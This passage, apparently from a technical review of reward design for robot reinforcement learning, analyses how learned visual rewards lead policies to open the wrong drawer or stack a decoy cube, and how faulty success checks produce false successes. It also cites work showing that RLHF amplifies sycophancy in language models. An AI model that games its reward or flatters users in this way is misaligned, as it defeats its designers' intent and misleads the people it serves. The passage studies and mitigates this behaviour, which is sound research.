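The researchers also rescored stored videos with different instructions. When they replaced "open the middle drawer" with "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below .02. But when they asked for the top drawer, scores rose from .68 to .75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and stayed near .6 for those that had opened the top drawer. Robometer seems to detect that a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

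Robometer did better in Liang and colleagues' own tests, where it picked the video that matched an instruction 98% of the time. Those tests paired videos from different tasks, which are easier to tell apart than two drawers.

Luo and colleagues relate this problem to a theoretical result in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a reward model's low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. The mismatch arises because prediction error is an average over the model's test data, while training changes which behaviour is common.

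A reward model can have a small average error and still lead an optimizer to pick a policy that always fails. As a made-up example, suppose wrong-drawer attempts make up 1% of the test videos, and the model scores them 0.8 instead of 0 but gets everything else right. Its average error is only 0.008. Suppose also that one policy opens the right drawer 70% of the time and otherwise fails with a score of 0, while another always opens the wrong drawer. Their learned rewards are 0.7 and 0.8, so an optimizer picks the second policy, even though its true reward is 0 and the first policy's is 0.7.

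### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple model of training explains why successes and wrong-object failures rise together. Suppose the optimizer tries to increase the average reward but pays a penalty for departing from the initial policy π₀. It chooses a policy π to maximize

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

Here τ is a possible rollout and r(τ) is its reward. The KL divergence measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A larger β limits optimization more, keeping the policy closer to where it started.

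At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one rollout to another can't increase the objective. Gaining probability for rollout τ changes the objective at a rate of r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)], apart from a constant that is the same for every rollout. If this quantity were higher for one rollout than for another, shifting probability towards the first would help, so at the optimum it must be equal for all of them. Solving for π gives

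π(τ) = π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore takes the initial policy's rollouts and multiplies the probability of each by an exponential function of its reward. To find the new share of an outcome such as "wrong drawer", one adds up the new probabilities of all rollouts with that outcome.

For the initial drawer policy, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 for all attempts. The other failures must then average about .18. If every attempt with the same outcome received its outcome's mean score, setting β to 0.5 would give:

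| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Multiplier e^{score/0.5} | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both become more common, because both score far above attempts that achieve little. The slightly higher score for the right drawer doesn't prevent the robot from learning to open the wrong one, since most of its initial attempts achieve little and training can replace them with either outcome.

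For weak optimization, e^{r/β} is approximately 1 + r/β. An outcome c then has a new share of roughly

p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts)/β]

A behavior's share of attempts rises if its mean reward is above the overall mean. A failure can therefore become more common if it outscores the robot's average attempt, even if it scores lower than a success. This is easier when the robot mostly fails, because the average is then low.

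*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. When optimization is weak, training makes agreement more frequent if agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The paper also shows that the size of the shift depends on how often each kind of answer occurs at the start. If a model almost never or almost always agrees, this kind of reweighting changes little.

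The calculation for the drawers leaves out variation within each outcome. Some wrong-object failures score near 1 and others near 0, and the exponential gives the high-scoring ones much more weight than their average score would. The value of β is also illustrative. PPO limits the size of each update but doesn't maximize this objective directly. It can also produce movements that the initial policy never made, while the formula only changes how often existing movements occur.

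Luo and colleagues removed the first simplification by reweighting the 512 initial attempts individually and choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. The method predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. It was less accurate with a different reward, a classifier trained on simulator labels, for which it predicted a 33-point rise in success and the actual rise was 16.

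### When stronger optimization makes success fall

As optimization gets stronger, an outcome's highest scores matter more than its average. Suppose one outcome always scores .6, while another scores 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, for a mean of .3. With β = 1, the first outcome gets the larger multiplier, at about 1.8 against 1.5. With β = 0.1, the first outcome's multiplier is about 400, but the second's is about 6,600, because e^{10} is so large.

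Luo and colleagues tested this situation with more restricted training. They left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed sets of starting noise. Each set led to somewhat different movements. On the drawer task, the selector could give almost all its probability to the sets with the highest Robometer scores.

In all five drawer runs with Robometer, the robot ended up opening the wrong drawer in 75% to 88% of attempts. Its success rate ended at 6% to 9%, a clear drop in three of the runs. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64. A selector trained on measured completion from the same starting point reached 54 successes, with one wrong-object failure. The Robometer runs show reward hacking even if opening the wrong drawer does no harm in itself.

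Luo and colleagues ran the selector experiment on both tasks, with two learned rewards and two training algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of 29 settings and fell or stayed about level in most of the others, so training on a flawed visual reward doesn't always increase them. In the 26 settings where the researchers could compute the reweighting, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89.

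Across the drawer settings with Robometer, the amount by which a failure outscored the average had a correlation of .80 with the later change in wrong-object failures. Accuracy before training, measured as the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, had a correlation of only .10 with that change.

### Predictions for two cubes

The explanation was fitted after the drawer results, so it might only describe those results. Luo and colleagues therefore used it to make predictions for a stacking task before they trained any policies. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was almost the same red in some settings and blue in others. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

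The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the near-red decoy and the target swapped places, the robot still chose each position about as often, so the swap largely reversed which cube it stacked. Each time the robot chose the decoy's position, it gave up a chance to stack the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks, not between decoy stacks and the average of all attempts.

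Robometer's scores also depended more on position than on which red cube the robot had stacked:

| Cube on the block | Picked up from the first position | Picked up from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

With the target cube in the first position and the decoy in the second, Robometer gave a score of .55 for doing the task and .67 for stacking the wrong cube, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common. With the cubes swapped, it gave .73 for the target and .52 for the decoy, so they predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

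They also predicted no increase for a third setup, in which the target stayed in the first position but training alternated between the near-red and blue decoys. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy chose the same position for both decoys, so the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red.

All three predictions held. In the first setup, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two setups, they fell from 18% to zero, and the success rate reached 88% and 84%. Training on measured success in the first setup also eliminated wrong-object stacks.

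The first two setups used the same reward model, robot, instruction and pair of cubes, and differed only in where each cube was placed. So a reward model can train a robot well in one arrangement and badly in another that looks almost identical. An engineer who tested only the second setup would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### A check before training

An engineer can use the same reasoning to test a reward model before training the policy on it. The engineer records the initial policy's attempts, has a program or person label the outcomes, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they could replace, the test predicts that these failures will become more common.

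Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies that fine-tuned the full denoising network. These are the seven that used the original reward models:

| Study | Wrong-object mean | Mean of competing attempts | Predicted to rise? | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
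| Drawer, warm start, Robometer | .70 | .34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first | .67 | .55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | .52 | .73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoys | about .45 | .67 | no | 18% → 0% |

The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, although the researchers worked out two of them, those for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, after training. The nine studies share robots, tasks and initial policies, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated experiments would. No one has tried the test on a task like pouring or folding, where failures are harder to sort into a few types.

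To use the test, the engineer has to know which attempts a failure could replace. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared the failure with all attempts, because opening the wrong drawer could replace any of them. The same comparison would have given the wrong answer in the second stacking setup, since decoy stacks averaged .52 and all attempts averaged .34. Getting the right answer there required knowing that the policy chose cubes by position.

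The check also covers only failures that the initial policy already makes. If a failure occurs once in a thousand attempts, 512 recordings have about a 60% chance of containing no example of it. Training could still produce and reinforce that failure over 5,040 attempts.

Robometer's good results on failures in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues do not replace this check, because a failure can score well below most successes and still score higher than the robot's average attempt.

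### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, gentler training only slows it. In the warm-start experiment, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the requested instruction. Because Robometer confuses the drawers, the difference was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes.

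Another simple idea is to give no reward if any object not named in the instruction moves by more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Their successful repair changes the images that the reward model sees. After an attempt, the program restores the simulator state at each of the eight frames and moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were, renders new images, and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position and the middle one still closed.

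On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, while the mean score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the mean for all attempts, .27, so the check predicted that they would not increase. Consistent with that prediction, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points over three training runs, and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7 points. Both results are close to those from measured completion.

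In the stacking setup where Robometer had failed, three runs with the new images each ended with no wrong-object stacks and 102 to 106 successes out of 128. On the real cabinet, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%. Rendering the images a second time without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

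The method needs no completion labels, but it needs a list of the objects each instruction names and a simulator that can reset individual objects. In both tasks, a program with access to the simulator could also measure completion directly. Re-rendering would be more useful where success is hard to define in code but the relevant objects are easy to list.

It would be a poor choice where the other objects matter. If a robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase on the way, the new images show the vase standing, so the reward model cannot penalize the accident.

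## What a measured completion signal prevents and what it misses

If a program can measure how far each drawer is open, an engineer can replace the learned reward with one based only on task completion. Each rollout then earns 1 if the middle drawer is open far enough and 0 if it isn't, whatever else the robot did.

### Exploits that stop paying

Learned rewards give credit for things that usually accompany success, such as a pulling motion, a final image that resembles the goal, or a gripper resting on the handle. A reward for measured completion gives no credit for any of them. A gripper that slips off the handle and finishes the pulling motion earns 0, and so does one that opens the upper drawer instead. If the attempt ends at success, the robot also can't collect the reward twice by closing the drawer and opening it again.

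Under the reweighting rule from the drawer experiment, a type of failure becomes more common when it scores above the average attempt. When every success earns 1 and every failure earns 0, that average equals the success rate, so no type of failure can score above it. This fits the control runs by Luo and colleagues, where training on the drawer's measured position raised success with no clear change in wrong-object failures.

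Without discounting, a policy's expected return under this reward is its measured success rate. If the true reward is also measured success, both rewards rank all policies identically and the robot has nothing to hack. Discounting can make the rankings differ slightly. With γ = 0.99, a policy that opens the drawer at step 50 in 60% of attempts has a value of about 0.36, while one that opens it at step 100 in 90% of attempts has a value of about 0.33. The optimizer would therefore pick the faster, less reliable policy.

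### The price of rewarding only success

The drawback of rewarding only completion is that a robot that never succeeds gets no reward. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *SimpleVLA-RL*, using a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that is built on a vision-language model and outputs robot movements. They gave each simulated attempt a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts made from the same starting scene.

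The robot makes eight attempts at each scene. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, then gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages its actions:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

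If a robot succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success is (1 − p)⁸. At p = 1%, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The last column below shows the average number of attempts the robot makes for each group that contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate | Groups with mixed outcomes | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
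| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | about 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 |

Li and colleagues discard the uniform groups and keep sampling until the training batch contains only mixed ones. This stops the uniform groups from diluting each update, but the robot still has to make the discarded attempts. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the same difficulty in software agents and notes that a group of failures contains no successful attempt to reinforce.

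To see how much the starting point matters, Li and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate different numbers of demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning. These are average success rates on five two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark:

| Demonstrations per task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

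In picking up two bottles, the policy with 100 demonstrations improved from a 1.2% success rate to only 4.3%, while the policy with 1,000 demonstrations improved from 29.7% to 68.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards require a minimum level of initial skill. But the starting success rate can't be the whole explanation, because tasks with similar starting rates improved by very different amounts. With 100 demonstrations, the success rate for moving a can next to a pot rose from 9.4% to 51.6%, while the rate for placing a phone on a stand rose from 10.1% to 18.8%.

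This drawback is a common reason for returning to a proxy. Dharna and colleagues give the example of the computer game NetHack, where a program can easily detect that a player has won, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning.

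### Getting to the first success

Demonstrations can also help, because they can bring the robot close enough to success for it to learn from the outcome reward. An early version of this idea changes where attempts begin. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When attempts began with both bricks on the table and only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm never learned the task.

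Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper didn't help either. The researchers then ran a trained controller for a random number of steps before letting the learner take over. Some attempts began just short of a finished stack, where even clumsy movements could earn the reward, and others began further back. With this change, every training run produced reliable stacking within a million time steps, which is less than an hour on 16 simulated arms.

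Researchers now more often train the policy itself on demonstrations first, as Li and colleagues did. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, imitating a single demonstration per task gave an average success rate of 48.9%. Reinforcement learning on binary outcomes raised this to 96.9%, above the 91.0% the policy reached by imitating the full set of demonstrations. On LIBERO's long tasks, the rate rose from 17.3% to 91.7%. The method needed fewer demonstrations, but the robot still practised extensively in simulation.

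Errors from having only successful demonstrations matter less in this arrangement than with a learned reward. The demonstrations affect which movements the robot tries first but don't determine what earns reward, so a failure that resembles a demonstration still earns 0.

*Z-1* (2026), a method for training VLA models, uses the same completion signal but rewards earlier successes more. When all the attempts in a group succeed, each one's advantage is its reward minus the lowest reward in the group. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give advantages of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the group still contributes to training. This helps a robot that already succeeds, but it doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails.

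*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) addresses that second case. A VLM is given a recording of an attempt, infers how the robot responded to its instruction, and rewrites the instruction for the next attempt. A new instruction can change the whole attempt, whereas random noise in the actions mostly produces small variations on the same failure. The paper reports that robots learned successful policies even from starting points where they earned no reward. Using a VLM this way seems safer than using it to judge attempts, because a poor suggestion wastes an attempt but earns no reward.

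Binary rewards don't always work well, even with a capable starting policy. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) compared a binary reward with one that also distinguishes efficient successes from less efficient ones, using the VLA model π₀.₅ and objects in random starting positions. Training on the binary reward failed to converge reliably, while the policy trained on the other reward learned faster and reached higher final success on every task. Rewarding efficiency has its own risk, since the quickest route may pass close to something breakable.

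### Pushing the can instead of lifting it

Li and colleagues noticed that outcome rewards also changed how the robot did some tasks. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. It also pushed objects in other tasks that involved placing one beside another. The researchers named this behaviour "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut.

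The researchers regard pushing the can as a valid discovery by the robot. Pushing and grasping earn the same reward if the can ends up in the right place, so the robot can use whichever works better. A reward learned from the demonstrations might well have scored the push poorly because no demonstrator pushed anything.

Whether pushcut is reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they only wanted the can beside the pot, the robot did the task. If they wanted it to lift the can, perhaps because an open can might spill or the table might scratch, the completion condition left out part of the task. When the policy started from 1,000 demonstrations, training raised the can task's success rate from 28.1% to 61.2%. If every success before training was a clean lift and every success after it was a push, the average true reward would fall below its starting level, as Laidlaw and colleagues'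 definition of reward hacking requires, only if a push were worth less than about 46% of a lift (0.281/0.612 ≈ 0.46).

The push may also depend on the simulator, because how far a can slides and whether it tips over depend on friction, which simulators only approximate. Li and colleagues tested other tasks on real arms, but not this one, so it is unknown whether the push works outside simulation.

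### Completion conditions that a failure can satisfy

The pushed can really was next to the pot. A worse problem is when the condition holds but the robot hasn't done what the instruction requires. This can happen because people write these conditions by hand.

The Lego experiment includes a well-known early case of reward hacking. To help the arm learn, Popov and colleagues tried adding an intermediate reward of 0.25 for grasping the first brick, with the full reward of 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, since it was expected to be that high only if the arm was holding it. In one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Presumably this raised that point high enough while the brick was still on the table. The flipped brick met the condition for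 grasping but not for stacking, so the case is a warning about hand-written conditions in general rather than an example of rewarding only the final outcome and having it fail.

Final conditions have similar faults. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checks for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and success-check code, proposed situations where the two might disagree, and wrote programs to create them in the simulator. A separate VLM looked at images of the result without seeing the code. Two people then confirmed all the reported faults.

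The audit found 61 faults across 49 tasks. Forty produced false positives, and 21 rejected attempts that did what the instruction asked. One task was to place a computer mouse on a stand. The program checked that the mouse was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the robot had commanded its gripper to open, but it didn't check the height of the mouse or whether the fingers had let go. In the test, the robot was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand when the program recorded a success.

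About half of the faults in RoboTwin 2.0 came from checks that read a substitute signal of this kind, usually the gripper command. Other checks left out part of the instruction, such as shaking a bottle after lifting it, or allowed too large a target area. A few recorded success too early, for example while a stack of blocks was toppling.

Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored attempts by released policies. On RoboTwin 2.0, between 3.3% and 10.2% of each policy's recorded successes were false. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. In the bell-pressing task, π₀.₅ lost all its successes because its gripper stopped above the bell, and the success rate of another policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20%.

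These rates come from finished policies, and the paper didn't train any policy on the faulty checks. Training could make the problem worse, because a false positive gets the same reward of 1 as a real success. Suppose a robot presses the bell in 5% of attempts and stops just above it in 15%, and the check counts both as successes. Reweighting would multiply both shares by the same factor. If training eliminated all the attempts that get a reward of 0, the robot would press the bell in 25% of attempts and stop above it in 75%, and the recorded success rate would be 100%.

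SimpleVLA-RL used RoboTwin 2.0 both to train its policies and to test them in simulation, where average success over 12 tasks rose from 38.3% to 68.8%. That gain would include any false positives the policies learned to produce. The paper also reports tests on real arms, which are a more independent check. Across four tasks with 50 trials each, policies trained only in simulation succeeded 38.5% of the time, up from 17.5% before reinforcement learning, and success at pressing the bell rose from 30% to 60%. So the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the simulated checks, though the audit didn't rescore these policies.

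Checks can also reject valid attempts. One RoboTwin task was to place a stapler on a mat, but the check also required a particular orientation that the instruction didn't mention. The policy Evo-1 got no credit under this check but succeeded in most attempts under the repaired one. Reinforcement learning on the original check would have given Evo-1 a reward of 0 every time, as if it couldn't do the task.

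### Collisions and undone work

Even a correct completion condition covers only what the engineer included in it. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot safety, separates successful attempts into safe and unsafe ones, so that

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

An outcome reward trains a policy to succeed more often, whether or not it succeeds safely. Suppose one policy succeeds safely in 50% of attempts and unsafely in 10%, while another succeeds safely in 40% and unsafely in 30%. The second earns more reward because its total success rate is 70%, compared with 60% for the first.

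Such cases are common enough to matter. *SafeManip* (2026) tested policies on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, and found that they violated at least one safety condition in 29% to 42% of attempts, depending on the policy. Some of those attempts were successes. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark with obstacles, reports collision rates of 0.09 to 0.15 even in uncluttered scenes. In one example, a robot knocked down a bottle while carrying another object.

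SafeManip also found that, in situations where the robot could violate a safety condition, the violation rate was about 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. Training a robot to succeed more often may therefore also make it somewhat safer. But the finding compares different attempts by the same policy, and the scenes in which robots fail may simply be harder.

An engineer could reward only safe successes. This guards against every hazard that the program can measure, but it makes rewards rarer, which slows learning. The rule that withheld reward if any other object moved by 1 mm failed because it rejected nearly all of the drawer robot's early successes.

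Subtracting a penalty for each violation avoids that problem but can teach the robot to do nothing. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 10% of attempts and hits something in 20%, with a reward of 1 for each success and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Attempting the task then gives an average reward of −0.1, while staying still gives 0. SafeStage warns that a policy can have a low violation rate because it rarely acts. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports how often the robot touches an object relevant to the task.

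Later actions can also undo what the robot has achieved. *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen et al., 2019) studied this in block stacking, where the robot can knock over the stack while correctly grasping the next block. A sensor in the gripper would still report a successful grasp. The researchers therefore rewarded each successful grasp or placement only if the stack was at least as tall afterwards as before. When the stack got shorter, the action earned 0 and they reset the scene.

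The full system raised success at stacking four simulated cubes from 13% to 100%, and this rule contributed most to the improvement. The trained policy also completed a stack in every trial on a real robot without further training. However, the method needs a measurement of progress, in this case the height of the stack.

Song and colleagues' fix is simpler and works with a plain outcome reward. The program records a success only after the condition has held for one second. This excludes a toppling stack, but not a cup left at the edge of a table, where the next bump may knock it off.

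### Simulator state, sensors and people

| Source of the measurement | Main cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Writing and testing a condition for each task | The program reads the wrong quantity, omits a requirement or relies on faulty physics |
| Sensors on a real robot or object | Installing and maintaining hardware for each task | The sensor responds to something other than completion |
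| Human observer | Someone's time at every attempt | The person has a poor view, loses concentration or applies the rule inconsistently |

Once the success condition is written, checking it against simulator state takes almost no further effort, so it suits training that needs thousands of attempts. Testing the condition only on successful demonstrations repeats the weakness of reward models trained on successes, because the test includes no failures that the condition might wrongly accept. Song and colleagues tested their repairs on 1,233 attempts by scripted experts, to confirm that good attempts still passed, and on the situations that had exposed the faults.

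On a real robot, a single sensor can replace a complicated calculation. Popov and colleagues suggested detecting a finished stack with a contact sensor on the lower brick, but such a sensor might also respond if the gripper pressed on that brick directly. Hundt and colleagues list the gripper's built-in grasp detector, alongside human supervision, as one possible source of success signals for individual actions. That detector can show that the fingers are holding something, but not whether it is the right block.

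A robot's own success signal can often be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that the robot had flagged as successful and found that 238 of 500 object transfers and 159 of 500 insertions had actually failed. The researchers varied the objects' positions and friction, so these rates don't apply to robots in general.

People can judge tasks that no simple sensor covers, and they can reject an attempt that succeeded by knocking a lid into a bowl. They also make mistakes, as they did with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their main drawback is the time they need. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a platform for training VLA models, used 5,120 simulated attempts per task. If each real attempt took a minute, including putting the objects back, someone would have to watch for about 85 hours per task.

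Human labels are practical when the robot needs far fewer attempts. In Lee and colleagues' drawer experiment, training was so short that the person giving rewards may have judged fewer than a hundred attempts. That was enough because the pretrained policy already opened the drawer sometimes.

The robot policy π*₀.₆ (2025) also learns from one success label per attempt. The label determines the reward at each step:

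- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

A success that takes 200 steps therefore has a total reward of −199. Without the constant failure penalty C, failing after 20 steps would total −19, so the robot could score higher by giving up quickly, as in the termination bias of adversarial imitation. C has to exceed 180 here for the success to score higher. If a quick failure is mislabeled as a success, the penalty isn't applied, and the failure would score higher than a slow success.

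## Using completion labels to build dense rewards

A reward for completion alone gives a robot nothing to learn from until it succeeds, while a learned progress score can mislead it, for example by guiding it to the wrong drawer. Several methods therefore combine the two, keeping the completion reward as the goal and adding a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, to help the robot reach it. In some, the completion signal also labels the training data for the dense reward, so the reward model learns from the robot's own successes and failures.

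### How a dense reward can outweigh completion

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. A rollout earns 1 for completing the task, plus w times its average progress score, where the engineer chooses the weight w. Take a made-up progress model that confuses the two drawers:

| How the rollout ends | Completion | Average progress | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer open | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
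| Upper drawer open, middle closed | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| No drawer open | 0 | 0.1 | 40% | 10% |

The wrong drawer has the higher average because the robot keeps collecting progress rewards there until time runs out, whereas a success ends the attempt.

Policy A has a value of 0.60 + 0.34w and policy B has a value of 0.40 + 0.61w, so B has the higher value once w exceeds about 0.74. At w = 1, B's value is 1.01 and A's is 0.94, even though B succeeds less often.

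Comparing single rollouts would not reveal this. A rollout that opens the wrong drawer earns 0.8w and a successful one earns 1 + 0.5w, so the failure earns more only when w is above 3.3. At w = 1 every success earns more than every failure, but optimization still favors the worse policy, B, because so few of its attempts earn almost nothing.

A smaller weight corrects the ranking here but gives the robot less help in finding its first success. The safe weight also depends on which policies training compares. If B succeeded in 58% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 32%, the limit would drop to about 0.09. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem at any weight, but the methods below mostly reward the score itself, so the source and size of that score matter.

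### One discriminator for each stage

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) limits the dense reward so that it can never outweigh moving to the next stage of a task. The method needs a stage indicator for each stage, a yes-or-no test of the simulator's state. For opening a cabinet door, the tests check whether the robot has grasped the handle, whether the door is open far enough, and whether the door has stopped moving.

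The robot trains on a set of objects, and the program groups rollouts by the highest stage they reached. The discriminator for stage k is trained to distinguish rollouts that got past stage k from those that didn't. Demonstrations are optional and count as successes.

In adversarial imitation, once a policy imitates the demonstrator well, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, so it can't provide a useful reward for training another robot. A classifier trained on completion labels avoids this problem because successes and failures remain different however good the policy gets. Completion labels also solve the problem of the drawer opened by its top edge, because that attempt now counts as a positive example.

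The reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(D_k(s′))

where D_k is the output of that stage's discriminator. The tanh function keeps the second term between −α and α. The lowest reward in stage k + 1 is therefore above k + 1 − α, and the highest in stage k is below k + α, so the next stage always has the higher reward if α is less than 1/2. Mu and colleagues used 1/3.

For the chest of drawers, stage 0 could last until the gripper holds the middle handle. A robot that opened the upper drawer would still be in stage 0, so it would receive less than 1/3 per step even if the discriminator scored the result far too high. Holding the correct handle would earn at least 2/3. The stage indicators limit how much reward the robot can get by acting on the wrong object, provided they check the right one.

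Ordering the stages doesn't by itself remove the incentive to wait. Mu and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.8, so a robot that stays in stage 2 and collects 2.3 per step gets a discounted total of 11.5. Staying in the completed state at 3 per step gives a total of 15, but if the program ended the episode at success and gave the 3 only once, the robot would get more reward by waiting in stage 2.

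Mu and colleagues mainly wanted a reward that could train new robots on new objects. They froze the discriminators after the practice phase and used the reward to train fresh policies on objects from ManiSkill, a simulated benchmark:

- picking up and placing, learned on 74 objects and reused on about 1,600
- turning on a faucet, learned on 10 faucets and reused on 50
- opening a cabinet door, learned on 4 doors and reused on 6

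The reused reward trained better policies than the stage number alone in all three families. For placing objects and turning faucets, it did about as well as the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors has more than 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers over a month. DrS needed two yes-or-no tests in addition to the benchmark's success signal.

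Two ablations on the placing task show that reusing the reward depends on both the stages and the success labels. Mu and colleagues first kept the stages but went back to a discriminator that compares the demonstrator with the policy. They then kept the success labels but removed the stages. Both versions solved the training tasks about as well as the full method, but failed to train new policies on the test objects. A reward that works while the discriminator is still learning can therefore be useless once the discriminator is frozen.

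The stages aren't always necessary. A reward learned with a single discriminator transferred to a simple navigation task with the doorways moved, and to a simulated running robot with stiffer front joints. On the placing task, two stages also worked, but more slowly than three. Loosening the "object is placed" stage test from 2.5 cm to 10 cm made little difference, because the final success condition stayed the same.

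The indicators are the weak point, since someone has to write a small completion condition for each one. The Lego experiment showed how a test for "grasped" can go wrong, and in DrS a false positive on such a test would raise the reward by a whole stage. Robots can also meet final conditions in unexpected ways. Mu and colleagues left out single-door cabinets because a robot readily learns from a sparse reward to open them by kicking the side of the door.

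They measured success and learning speed, but not whether robots exploited the reward. They write that robots easily exploited the flaws in ORIL, an older reward trained only on recorded data. Their evidence is that those robots never succeeded, which could equally mean that the reward varied too little for the robots to learn from it.

### Rewarding visits to the states of successful episodes

A single completion label per episode can be enough. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train one discriminator on the robot's successful and failed episodes and keep updating it as the robot practises. Their reward is

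r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ clip_β( log [w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)] )

Here r_out is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. At a given time step, w⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot was in state s and took action a, and w⁻ is the corresponding share of failed episodes. The clip function keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the dense term.

Suppose at step 30 the gripper is pulling the middle handle in 90% of successful episodes and 30% of failed ones. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1, so the robot gets a bonus for pulling that handle at that step. If only failed episodes have the upper drawer open at step 30, the logarithm is minus infinity, which is clipped to −β, the largest possible penalty.

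Counting visits is impossible with camera images, because no two are exactly alike. Tsao and colleagues instead train the discriminator on equal numbers of examples from successes and failures. If the discriminator outputs f, then f/(1 − f) estimates the ratio.

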